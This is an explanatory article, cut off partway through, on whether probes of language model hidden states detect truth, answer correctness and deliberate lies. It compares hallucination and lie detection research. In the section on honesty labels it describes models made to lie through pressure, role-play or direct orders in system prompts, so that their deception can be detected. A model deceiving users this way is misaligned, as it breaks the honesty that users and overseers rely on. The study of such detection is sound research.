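# How language models internally represent truth and correctness, and whether hallucination probes and lie probes read the same signal

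## Two lines of research that read truth from a model's internal states

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and to produce each piece it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal states. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether a statement is true. Two lines of research use such probes. Hallucination detection looks for wrong answers, whatever their cause, while lie detection looks for assertions that the model itself represents as false. They have reached similar results with similar tools, so their probes may well detect the same signal. But a probe can succeed for several reasons, and most experiments cannot distinguish them.

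"Takes to be false" is shorthand, because whether language models have beliefs is disputed. In practice, researchers ask the model the same question under neutral conditions and under instructions to mislead. If it answers "Paris" in the first case and "Lyon" in the second, they treat "Lyon" as something the model takes to be false.

### Hidden states

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token has a list of numbers that is updated by a series of layers, each drawing on the tokens before it. The numbers after the last layer determine the next token. The list for one token after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) used two models with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states, or about 1.3 million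 numbers. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters (numbers learned in training), has 8,192 numbers per hidden state. The data in any one experiment vary in far fewer dimensions than that. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimate that their data effectively varied in fewer than 100.

Training a probe requires choosing a layer and a token. Information flows only forward through the text, so the state at the end of a question cannot reflect which answer the model will go on to write when several are possible. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The obvious token to probe is "Hartford", and a probe on the last token of the sentence may miss much of the information about whether the answer is correct.

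### Linear probes, with a worked example

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A linear probe scores each point by how far it lies along one direction in that space. Researchers usually find this direction in one of two ways.

Logistic regression turns a hidden state x into a probability:

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w·x multiplies each number in the state by its own weight and adds up the products, b shifts the cut-off, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the sum of −[y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x))] over all examples, where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. This sum grows fast when the probe assigns a probability near 1 to the wrong label.

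The difference-of-means probe needs no such search. It takes the average state of the true statements, μ⁺, and the average state of the false ones, μ⁻, and scores a new state by

s(x) = θ·(x − m), where θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and m = (μ⁺ + μ⁻) / 2

A positive score reads as true.

In a toy model, each hidden state consists of two numbers. Two true statements give (3,1) and (5,3), and two false ones give (0,1) and (2,3). The class means are (4,2) and (1,2), so the direction from false to true is (3,0) and the midpoint is (2.5,2). A new statement gives the state (4,5), which differs from the midpoint by (1.5,3). Its score is 3 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 = 4.5, which is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

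Logistic regression classifies the new state differently, even though the two probes classify all four training points identically. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that, on cleanly separable data, logistic regression drifts towards the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Here that gives the direction (1,−1). Subtracting the second number from the first gives 2 for both true statements and −1 for both false ones. The new state also gives −1, so this probe classifies it as false.

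Whether the difference of means or logistic regression gives the right answer depends on how the data were generated. Suppose truth adds (3,0) to a state, and some unrelated feature of the sentence adds (2,2). The four training points are then (0,1) alone, with either addition, and with both. The difference of means finds the direction in which truth moves a state. But the point (4,5), which is (0,1) plus twice the unrelated feature, is a false statement that logistic regression classifies correctly and the difference of means does not. The direction in which truth moves a state can therefore differ from the best direction for classifying statements. Marks and Tegmark use the plain difference for the direction. To classify new data of the same kind, they replace θ·x with θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ measures how states vary within each class. This tilts the boundary much as logistic regression does.

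The usual measure of success is AUROC. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines it for correct and incorrect answers as the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. In the toy example, the difference-of-means probe gives the true statements scores of 1.5 and 7.5, and the false ones −7.5 and −1.5. The true statement scores higher in all four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 1. If the statement at (4,5), which scores 4.5, is in fact false, there are six pairs. In one of them the false statement scores higher (4.5 against 1.5), so the AUROC drops to 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the probe ranks the examples backwards. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off, but a detector in use does, so lie-detection papers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average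 of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed.

### Three labels

A probe learns whatever its labels teach it, and work on truth inside language models uses three different ones.

The truth label applies to a statement that the model reads but does not generate. Marks and Tegmark made true and false statements by filling templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" with matching or mismatching names. They used only simple facts that the models very likely knew, because they wanted to study how models represent truth rather than test their general knowledge.

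The correctness label describes the model's own answer. Orgad and colleagues asked a model questions, let it answer freely, and compared each answer with a reference, labeling it 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. Each dataset built this way fits only one model, because other models make different mistakes.

The honesty label is the hardest to get. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They use only trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. For each question, they generate one answer under a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that encourages honesty and another under a system prompt that induces lying through pressure, role-play or a direct order. With 64 prompts of each kind, this yields about 5,000 samples. They concede that a role-play prompt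 may lead the model to believe the false statement, in which case the label is wrong.

A probe's name often doesn't show which label it was trained on. Azaria and Mitchell put "lying" in their title, but they labeled their 6,084 sentences by whether each was true. They made false sentences by swapping entries between rows of a table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34", and in their main test the model read the sentences without asserting anything. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) list the training data of earlier "truth", "lie" and "deception" probes. One probe that they call a lie probe uses the same sentences about cities and Spanish words as the matching truth probe. The only differences are that a user first asks for a fact, the researchers write the true or false sentence into the model's reply, and the probe reads the token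 that ends the turn.

Other probes in their list have a label that fits none of the three. Two of them train only on true scientific statements, each placed once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be untruthful or dishonest. Since none of the statements is false, the probes learn to recognise the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control in which probes could still tell honest from deceptive instructions when the inserted reply stated nothing that could be true or false.

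Research on hallucination also uses its labels loosely. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, train on pairs of answers from existing benchmarks, one factual and one hallucinated. The model reads these answers rather than writing them, so the hallucinated ones are not its own mistakes. If a hallucination probe and a lie probe were both trained on the truth label, they may agree simply because of that shared training.

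*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined how often it would be fair to call it a lie when a probe finds the right answer and the model's output is wrong. It compared querying (asking the model and seeing which answer it gives more probability) with probing (training a classifier on its hidden states) in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. On one set of factual claims, GPT-J's output was right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. But in most disagreements across the three datasets, either the output or the probe was unsure. Only one dataset had many cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong, and the probe also made many errors on that dataset. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right.

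### Four findings that both lines report

A simple linear probe separates true statements from false ones well in Marks and Tegmark's data. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that such a probe also separates hallucinations from other outputs well in the three models it covers.

The signal is clearest around the middle layers. Lee and colleagues found their best hallucination probes there, and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes work in which deception detection starts near chance in the early layers and peaks around the middle.

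The truth signal strengthens with scale. Marks and Tegmark found that larger models separate true from false more generally, and Cooney and colleagues found across 31 models that lie detectors work better on more capable ones.

And it occupies few dimensions, to the point that Lee and colleagues could bring detection down to chance by removing a single direction.

### What a probe might be reading

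Four situations show how much these findings leave open. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) supplies examples of the first three. In a correct honest answer, a model completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Honolulu". In a wrong guess, it completes the same phrase about Brenda Johnston, of whom it has no knowledge, with "Portland". In a confident mistake, it writes that Obama was born in Chicago because the two names so often occur together in its training text. In a lie, a model that would normally say "Honolulu" produces the same sentence as in the confident mistake, but because someone has told it to mislead.

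At least five signals could help a probe tell some of these situations apart. The table gives the value each signal should take for questions of fact and for lies about things the model knows.

| Signal | Correct honest answer | Wrong guess | Confident mistake | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in the world | true | false | false | false |
| The model's own judgement | taken as true | undetermined | taken as true | taken as false |
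| Recall of stored associations | strong | weak | strong | undetermined |
| Confidence in the words produced | high | low | high | undetermined |
| Instruction or intention to deceive | absent | absent | absent | present |

Three cells have no fixed value. A model that has guessed may endorse or reject its guess when asked; Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected wrong answers of both kinds using the question "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" A lying model may retrieve "Honolulu" to avoid it, retrieve "Chicago" because of the old association, or name any city at all. Its confidence in the words depends on the instruction it was given. When von Klinski and colleagues instructed models to answer yes/no questions incorrectly, the wrong answer received more than 99% of the two answers' combined probability. If a model could choose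 any false city, the probability would presumably be spread much more thinly.

The other cells describe clear cases, but real answers can be less clear. A model can word a wild guess confidently, and an arithmetic error may have nothing to do with stored associations. The top row applies only in some cases, because a hidden state holds only what the model has computed. A probe can read truth in the world only if some part of that computation contains the right answer, even if the model then writes a different one.

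Hallucination research compares correct answers with a mixture of wrong guesses and confident mistakes. If most of the wrong answers are guesses, then truth, recall and confidence all change together, and a probe that reads any of them will score well. Lie research compares honest answers with lies, where truth, the model's judgement and the instruction to be honest or lie change together. A probe that reads the model's own judgement will detect every lie but classify confident mistakes as true, whereas a probe that reads truth in the world will classify those mistakes as false.

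### Why accuracy does not show which signal a probe reads

The oldest worry about probes is that they may do the work themselves. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on part-of-speech tagging, where a probe labels each word as noun, verb and so on from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag fixed wherever the word occurred. Nothing about grammar helps with this control task, so a probe can solve it only by memorising. The gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task is what they call selectivity:

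| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The small network gains only a tenth of a point on the real task and can memorize a great deal. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, which most of the work on truth uses. Hewitt and Liang's data also show that the layer with the highest probe accuracy is not necessarily the one that best represents the property. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were 0.6 points more accurate than those on its second, but those on the second were 5.4 points more selective.

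High selectivity in a truth probe rules out only memorisation. Random labels break the link with all five signals in the table at once, so a probe that reads recall is just as selective as one that reads truth. This is weaker evidence than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests when it takes high selectivity to indicate that the hidden states encode the target property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to properties of whole sentences, such as truth.

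A correctness probe can also score well by recognising hard questions and predicting "wrong" for all of them, without using any information about the answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* guards against this by comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline accounted for difficulty, but they still separated correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

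The direction a probe learns can even reflect the wording of the prompt. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, had models answer questions and then asked them "Is the proposed answer correct?" A difference-of-means probe on the model's internal state just before the reply reached an AUROC of 0.815. When they changed the question to "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" and kept the answers the same, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.650.

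To find out why, they took the hidden states for the same answer under different instructions and subtracted them. Since the answer had not changed, the differences could come only from the instructions, and they lay mostly in a few directions, typically eight. With those directions removed, the probe scored 0.802 on the reversed question, which had not been used to find them. So the original probe had been reading a judgement mixed with the form of the expected reply, which could not be seen from the score of 0.815.

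Belinkov's main objection is that a probe is connected to the model it examines only through the hidden states, so it may find information that the model never uses. He reviews experiments that test this by changing the hidden states, and their results conflict. In one, corrections based on a probe improved a model's handling of singular and plural verbs. In another, removing grammatical information that probes could read did not necessarily do much harm to the model's predictions. Researchers on truth run a similar test called steering, in which they add the probe's direction to the hidden states and observe the output. When Jang and colleagues did this, the models moved towards the verdict "correct", whereas random directions had essentially no effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects the models' verdicts, but it does not show that the direction represents truth, because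 a model's verdict should depend on its own judgement whether or not that judgement is right.

A better way to tell two signals apart is to find or build examples on which they disagree. Marks and Tegmark did this for truth and probable wording. In their plain sentences about cities, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the sentence. When "not" is inserted, the correlation is −0.63, because the model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that works on both sets cannot be reading probability alone. It could still be reading the model's own judgement, because that judgement very likely matches the truth on these facts.

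## A direction that separates true from false statements

Research on hallucination and research on deliberate lying both go back to the classifier that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. Cheang and colleagues cite it in their work on hallucination, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) cites it in work on deliberate lying, although the classifier's labels record only whether a sentence is true.

Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on hidden states from sentences about five topics and tested it on a sixth. Because the test topic was new, the network couldn't succeed by learning which cities or animals go with which properties. At the best layer, it correctly classified 71% of sentences as true or false for OPT-6.7B and 83% for LLaMA-2-7B. With LLaMA, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities, perhaps because the model's training text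 said more about cities.

Some of the 83% accuracy could come from wording alone. To check, they trained the same classifier on representations from BERT, an older language model, and it reached only 54%. BERT's representations capture wording well, so wording probably explains little of the 83%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this kind of baseline a floor and argues that a probe's score is evidence about a model only to the extent that it exceeds what simple inputs already predict.

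The classifier did worse on text the model wrote. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7B write 245 factual statements, about half of which human judges marked as true. Accuracy was at most 64%, because the classifier labeled about 70% of the statements as true. Tuning the threshold on part of the data raised accuracy to 71%. Some of the judges' labels were debatable. For example, they marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter.

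### Finding a direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already found a linear direction without telling the probe which statements were true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a yes/no question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Exactly one version is true. The method subtracts the average "Yes" state from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" state from the "No" versions, so that the answer word itself gives little away. It then looks for a linear probe whose two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, minimize

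[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, whereas one that gives 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the output accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 80%. The unusual prompt may have caused the drop, because Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions had much the same effect on the output. The result may therefore not show that a misled model still represents the correct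 answer, and the study did not test lying.

Any property that exactly one version of each question has, such as agreement with what most people believe, would also satisfy the two conditions. The conditions don't determine which end of the direction means "true" either, so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

### How Marks and Tegmark chose what to probe

Marks and Tegmark note that these early probes generalized badly in basic ways, for instance to sentences with "not". They suspected that the probes had learned properties that only correlated with truth in the training data, so they built datasets to prevent this. They wrote 1,980 comparisons of the form "x is larger than y", with numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine, and 1,980 more with "smaller". Other sets covered cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, and pairs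 of city statements joined by "and" or "or". In the "and" sentences, each half was true with probability 1/√2, about 71%, so that the whole sentence was true half the time. For false city statements, they chose wrong countries in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones, so a probe couldn't learn that sentences ending in "China" tend to be true. Another set contained 10,000 non-factual texts that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters for all the experiments.

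They used activation patching to decide which hidden states to probe. They gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", and compared the log-probabilities of TRUE and FALSE. Then they ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", saved the hidden states, and copied them one at a time into the Chicago run. If copying a state shifts the model's answer towards TRUE, the answer depends on something in that state.

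States at the city's name affected the verdict, presumably because they identify the city. So did late states at the end of the prompt, which already encode the word TRUE or FALSE. States at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it also had an effect. The statement is complete at that point and the verdict has not yet begun, so Marks and Tegmark guessed that these states store whether the statement is true. They probed the full stop at the deepest layer with this effect (layer 15 in the 13B model). In the 70B model, the full stop had this effect for cities but not for Spanish words, so there is less reason to probe it there. They probed the statements on their own, without asking the model to judge them.

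Their mass-mean probe is the difference-of-means probe from the worked example above. If the two classes form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, its tilted version has exactly the direction that logistic regression finds with unlimited data. The untilted direction, θ, is a separate guess at how a statement's truth changes the model's internal state, and the interventions below tested it.

### Transfer and model size

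The effect of model size was clearest in the number comparisons. In the 7B model, their representations clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" occurred. In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated clearly, but the direction from false to true for "larger" comparisons was the reverse of the direction for "smaller" ones. In the 70B model, the two directions were aligned.

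A direction that encodes "the first number is the bigger one" would produce such a reversal, since it correlates with truth in "x is larger than y" and with falsehood in "x is smaller than y". Marks and Tegmark argue that a dataset can contain one feature that correlates with truth in all datasets and another that does so only in some, and that a probe will follow whichever varies more. Training on statements together with their opposites makes the second feature useless for predicting truth, and it improved transfer even to unrelated subjects. In both larger models, every type of probe trained on "larger" and "smaller" together classified more than 95% of the Spanish sentences correctly. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets where true sentences tend to be improbable.

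Number comparisons and Spanish vocabulary seem to have little in common apart from truth and closely related properties, such as being commonly believed. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief with their statements, because the statements are uncontroversial.

Later work has confirmed the basic separation in newer models. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs on ordinary statements of 0.59, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 for Llama models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Most of the gain comes between 1 and 3 billion parameters, below the sizes Marks and Tegmark compared. However, their claim was about transfer, which is a harder test.

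*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports almost perfect separation of true from false in Llama 3.1 8B for simple statements about cities, including negated and joined statements. Probes trained on simple facts transferred much less well to statements that require the model to keep count, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five names, or to hold an intermediate result, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48". Instructing the model to judge correctness also changed the direction that a probe learned. Marks and Tegmark used neither multi-step statements nor instructions, so their results hold for recalled facts in plain sentences. Ying and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the kind of truth involved.

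### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions. They showed a model two statements about Spanish translations, each labeled true or false, and a third with no label. They added the probe's direction to the hidden states at the end of the third statement. They scaled the direction so that adding it would shift the probe's output from its value for an average false statement to its value for an average true one. They had trained most of the probes on statements about cities or numbers, so success would mean that the direction carried over to a new subject.

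They measured the effect as a share of the natural gap between true and false statements. Suppose the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.4 for false ones, and adding the direction raises the false ones to 0.4. They have then moved 0.8 of a gap of 1.0, so the effect is 0.8. The results for making false statements look true were:

| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference of means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference of means |
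|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

In the 13B model, the difference of means worked far better than logistic regression, although the two probes classified the Spanish sentences about equally well. This supports the idea that the best boundary between two classes can differ from the direction the model uses. In the 70B model, the gap was mostly small.

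Two results cast doubt on the view that these are simply truth directions. In the 13B model, training the probe on "smaller" statements as well as "larger" ones made it more accurate on Spanish sentences but reduced its effect on the verdict from 0.71 to 0.26. A direction learned from likely and unlikely text, with no true or false statements, worked about as well as several truth directions. Marks and Tegmark note that truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish set, so pushing a state towards "probable" may push the verdict towards TRUE. The opposite intervention, which made true statements look false, separated the probability direction from the truth directions more clearly. In the 70B model, the probability direction had an effect of 0.27 in that intervention, compared with at least 0.89 for every truth direction.

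### Why predicting text could produce a truth signal

Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting the next token, not for marking statements as true or false. Azaria and Mitchell suggested that telling true statements from false ones might still help with prediction. In their example, text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to continue by saying that people used to believe this, whereas text that says "The Earth orbits the sun" may go on to other planets.

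In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a model small enough to analyze. They assume that false statements tend to occur near other false statements. To support this, they use news articles in which annotators had labeled events, and find that two events from the same article are both "certain-false" about twice as often as they would be if the labels were independent. This is weak support, because the label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, and an article can report those truthfully.

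Their artificial training texts contain four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorized the facts but ignores whether the first pair was right must always bet on the correct second attribute with a probability of about ρ. If it tracks this, it can be nearly certain after a correct pair and spread its bets after a wrong one. With many possible attributes, the average saving approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

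H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

That is one full bit when half the texts are true, 0.72 bits at ρ = 0.8 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

The simplest version of their model has one layer, which averages information from the tokens so far and then normalizes the resulting state by dividing it by its length. After training, the layer responds to a subject by adding the subject's stored attribute and subtracting the subject itself. It responds to an attribute by adding the matching subject and subtracting the attribute. For "France, Paris", everything cancels because Paris and France are each added once and subtracted once. For "France, Rome", nothing cancels, which leaves plus Paris, minus France, plus Italy and minus Rome.

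The leftovers differ from one false statement to the next, so before normalization no single direction separates true statements from false ones. Suppose each leftover has size 1, as in the symmetric case. The state at the attribute token also contains two entries of size 1, one for the token and one for its position in the sequence. A true pair leaves only those two entries, so the state has length √2, and normalization reduces the position entry to 1/√2, or 0.71. A false pair has six entries of size 1 and length √6, so normalization reduces the position entry to 0.41. A linear probe can therefore tell every true pair from every false one by reading the position entry alone. The shorter state also makes the next prediction sharper, because dividing by a smaller length enlarges what the layer has retrieved for the second subject.

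Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on 512 subjects with ρ = 0.99. Learning went through two phases. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorized the facts and predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty, even after a false pair. True and false pairs became linearly separable only after about 7,500 batches. This change was quite sudden, and the model became less certain after false pairs at around the same time. The second phase came later with ρ = 0.999 and did not occur when the model was trained only on true texts. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases.

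The evidence is less direct for a full-sized model. In Llama 3 8B, putting two false sentences before a question, rather than two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable. Adding the difference-of-means direction at layer 11 tended to restore that probability. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows whether Llama's signal comes from cancellation and normalization, and Ravfogel and colleagues present this as only one possible mechanism. Their artificial texts contain a single kind of fact, and their small English models learned one relation at a time, so the theory does not yet explain why one direction would separate true from false statements about both cities and number comparisons. It also does not cover facts that follow logically from other facts.

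In the artificial texts, the "true" attribute of a subject is just the one that appears with it most often. Truth probes therefore detect whether a statement matches what the model has stored. They would label a misconception as true if it dominated the training text.

### Statements that look unfamiliar

If the signal depends on matching stored associations, unusual wording could disrupt it. Haller and colleagues tested this by rewriting statements with typos, stray punctuation or Yoda-style inverted word order, and by translating them into French and Spanish. They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. They trained and tested new probes on each rewritten set, so a low score could not simply mean that a probe had been trained on a different format. Negated sentences did not hurt these probes' performance.

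In most of the ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as perplexity rose. On Azaria and Mitchell's sentences, the slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the steepest of the ten. For the 8B model, the slope was four times as steep on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, at −1.76. Keeping only the questions the model had answered correctly did not flatten the slope.

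The result for the largest model seems to contradict Marks and Tegmark, who found that truth directions were more general in larger models. But it rests on one 70B model, and Haller and colleagues chose its layer from a fixed list (16, 20, 24, 28, the eighth from last and the last) that skips the whole middle of the 80-layer network. When they asked the models directly whether each statement was correct, the 70B model was more robust than the 8B one, with slopes of −0.37 and −0.64 respectively. The larger model could apparently still use knowledge that the probe no longer detected well.

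Unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain the results either. Translation lowered the AUROC a lot without raising perplexity. World history questions had a much steeper slope than sociology questions (−2.04 against −0.57) despite starting from lower perplexity, but they were also about ten times as long. Still, a high AUROC on short, clean sentences seems to be weak evidence of how well the method works on messier text.

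### Does Tarski's theorem rule out a truth direction?

Jansma (2026), in *Truth is not a direction*, raises a broader objection from logic. Alfred Tarski proved that a formal language with ordinary negation cannot define truth for all its own sentences if it can describe them. Jansma applies the argument to probes with the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The probe is wrong whichever answer it gives, because an output of TRUE makes the sentence false and an output of FALSE makes it true. Jansma concludes that no definable probe can exactly capture truth for a language rich enough to describe the probe and its outputs.

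The argument is sound, and English is rich enough for it to apply. Using a score between 0 and 1 doesn't avoid the problem. "This sentence is not true" could consistently receive 0.5, but "This sentence has a truth score less than 0.5" leads to a contradiction again.

But the argument applies to any fixed procedure for labeling sentences, including a neural network or a lookup table, and not just to directions. An actual probe is guaranteed to mislabel Jansma's sentence. This is not a paradox, because the probe's definite output makes the sentence either true or false.

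The probe must make that mistake only if the set includes a sentence about how the probe classifies that same sentence. The statements in Marks and Tegmark's factual sets, such as "The city of Paris is in France," are true or false regardless of any probe. A perfect classifier exists for any bounded set of such statements, since a list of the right answers would be one. Logic alone can't establish whether a linear one exists, because that depends on the model's hidden states.

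Evidence for a truth direction has to come from statements that the probe was not trained on. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a linear boundary can separate almost any 4,097 points however they are labeled, so perfect accuracy on the training statements would prove little. In a small test by Jansma, a probe on the model Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences, correctly classified 94% of 36 new ones. Its only errors on ordinary sentences were in arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five". It also handled "This sentence is written in English", which refers to itself without creating a paradox, but its scores became erratic on sentences about the probe's own output.

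## Reading the correctness of a model's own answers

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the statements and chose facts that the models very likely knew. A model's own answers are harder to judge, because it tends to make mistakes about things it doesn't know. Orgad and colleagues collected such answers from two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, one trained to follow instructions and one not. Their ten datasets included trivia, arithmetic, film reviews and Winobias, which tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to work out who a pronoun refers to.

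The models always wrote the most probable next token, so each gave only one answer per question. Orgad and colleagues dropped refusals, labeled the remaining answers, and trained linear probes at several token positions. They used separate data to choose the best layer for each position.

### Finding the answer inside the reply

Orgad and colleagues use the term "exact answer tokens" for tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in the earlier example. In practice, they had a language model pick these tokens out of the reply.

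The table gives AUROCs for the two instruction-tuned models. The method in the first row scores an answer by its lowest logit, the raw score the model gave a token before converting scores to probabilities. It uses no hidden states.

| What the detector reads | Mistral, TriviaQA | Mistral, Winobias | Mistral, arithmetic | Llama, TriviaQA | Llama, Winobias | Llama, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
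| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Hidden state at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Hidden state at the end of the reply | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Hidden state at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

Reading the signal at the exact answer instead of at the end of the reply raises Mistral's AUROC on trivia from 0.71 to 0.85, but Llama's only from 0.81 to 0.83. The exact answer is the best position in all six columns, and middle to later layers usually give the best results. The signal is strong just after the question, weakens as the reply begins, peaks at the exact answer, and rises again towards the end, but less far.

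### Predicting correctness before there is an answer

The early peak is odd if the probe reads whether an answer is true, because the model has not yet written one. On TriviaQA and Winobias, the probe at the end of the question already scores 70–82% as far above the guessing level of 0.5 as the probe at the exact answer does. On arithmetic, it scores about half as far above it.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, studied this early signal in three model families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took the hidden state after the question and before the first token of the reply, and looked for a direction that predicted whether the answer would be right. A direction found on general trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions. It predicted success better than the confidence the models stated, and better than baselines with no access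 to the internal states. It worked poorly on questions that require mathematical reasoning, perhaps because success there depends on steps the model has not yet carried out. The hidden state's position along this direction also tended to predict when models would reply "I don't know" without being told that they could.

The simplest explanation is that such a probe recognizes hard questions, the shortcut described in the first section. Another possibility is that the hidden state already contains the answer the model is about to write, since the question determines the answer if the model always takes the most probable token. Distinguishing these explanations requires several different answers to the same question.

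A question's difficulty can also be estimated without hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with baselines that use only features of the prompt. The models answered 62% of questions correctly in the easiest of three categories and 20% in the hardest, so the category alone is a good predictor. The probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best baseline over all questions and 2.5 points less accurate on obscure ones, but both differences are within the noise. The paper contrasts correctness with refusal. A model must encode refusal somewhere because it computes that decision itself, but it need not represent correctness, which is a relation between its answer and the world.

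### Two routes by which the signal reaches the answer

The hidden state at the exact answer can draw on both the question and the answer. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two contributions in 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. In their example, a model answers "What is the capital of South Carolina?" with "It is Columbia" and some further detail. The question's core tokens are "capital" and "South Carolina", and the exact answer is "Columbia".

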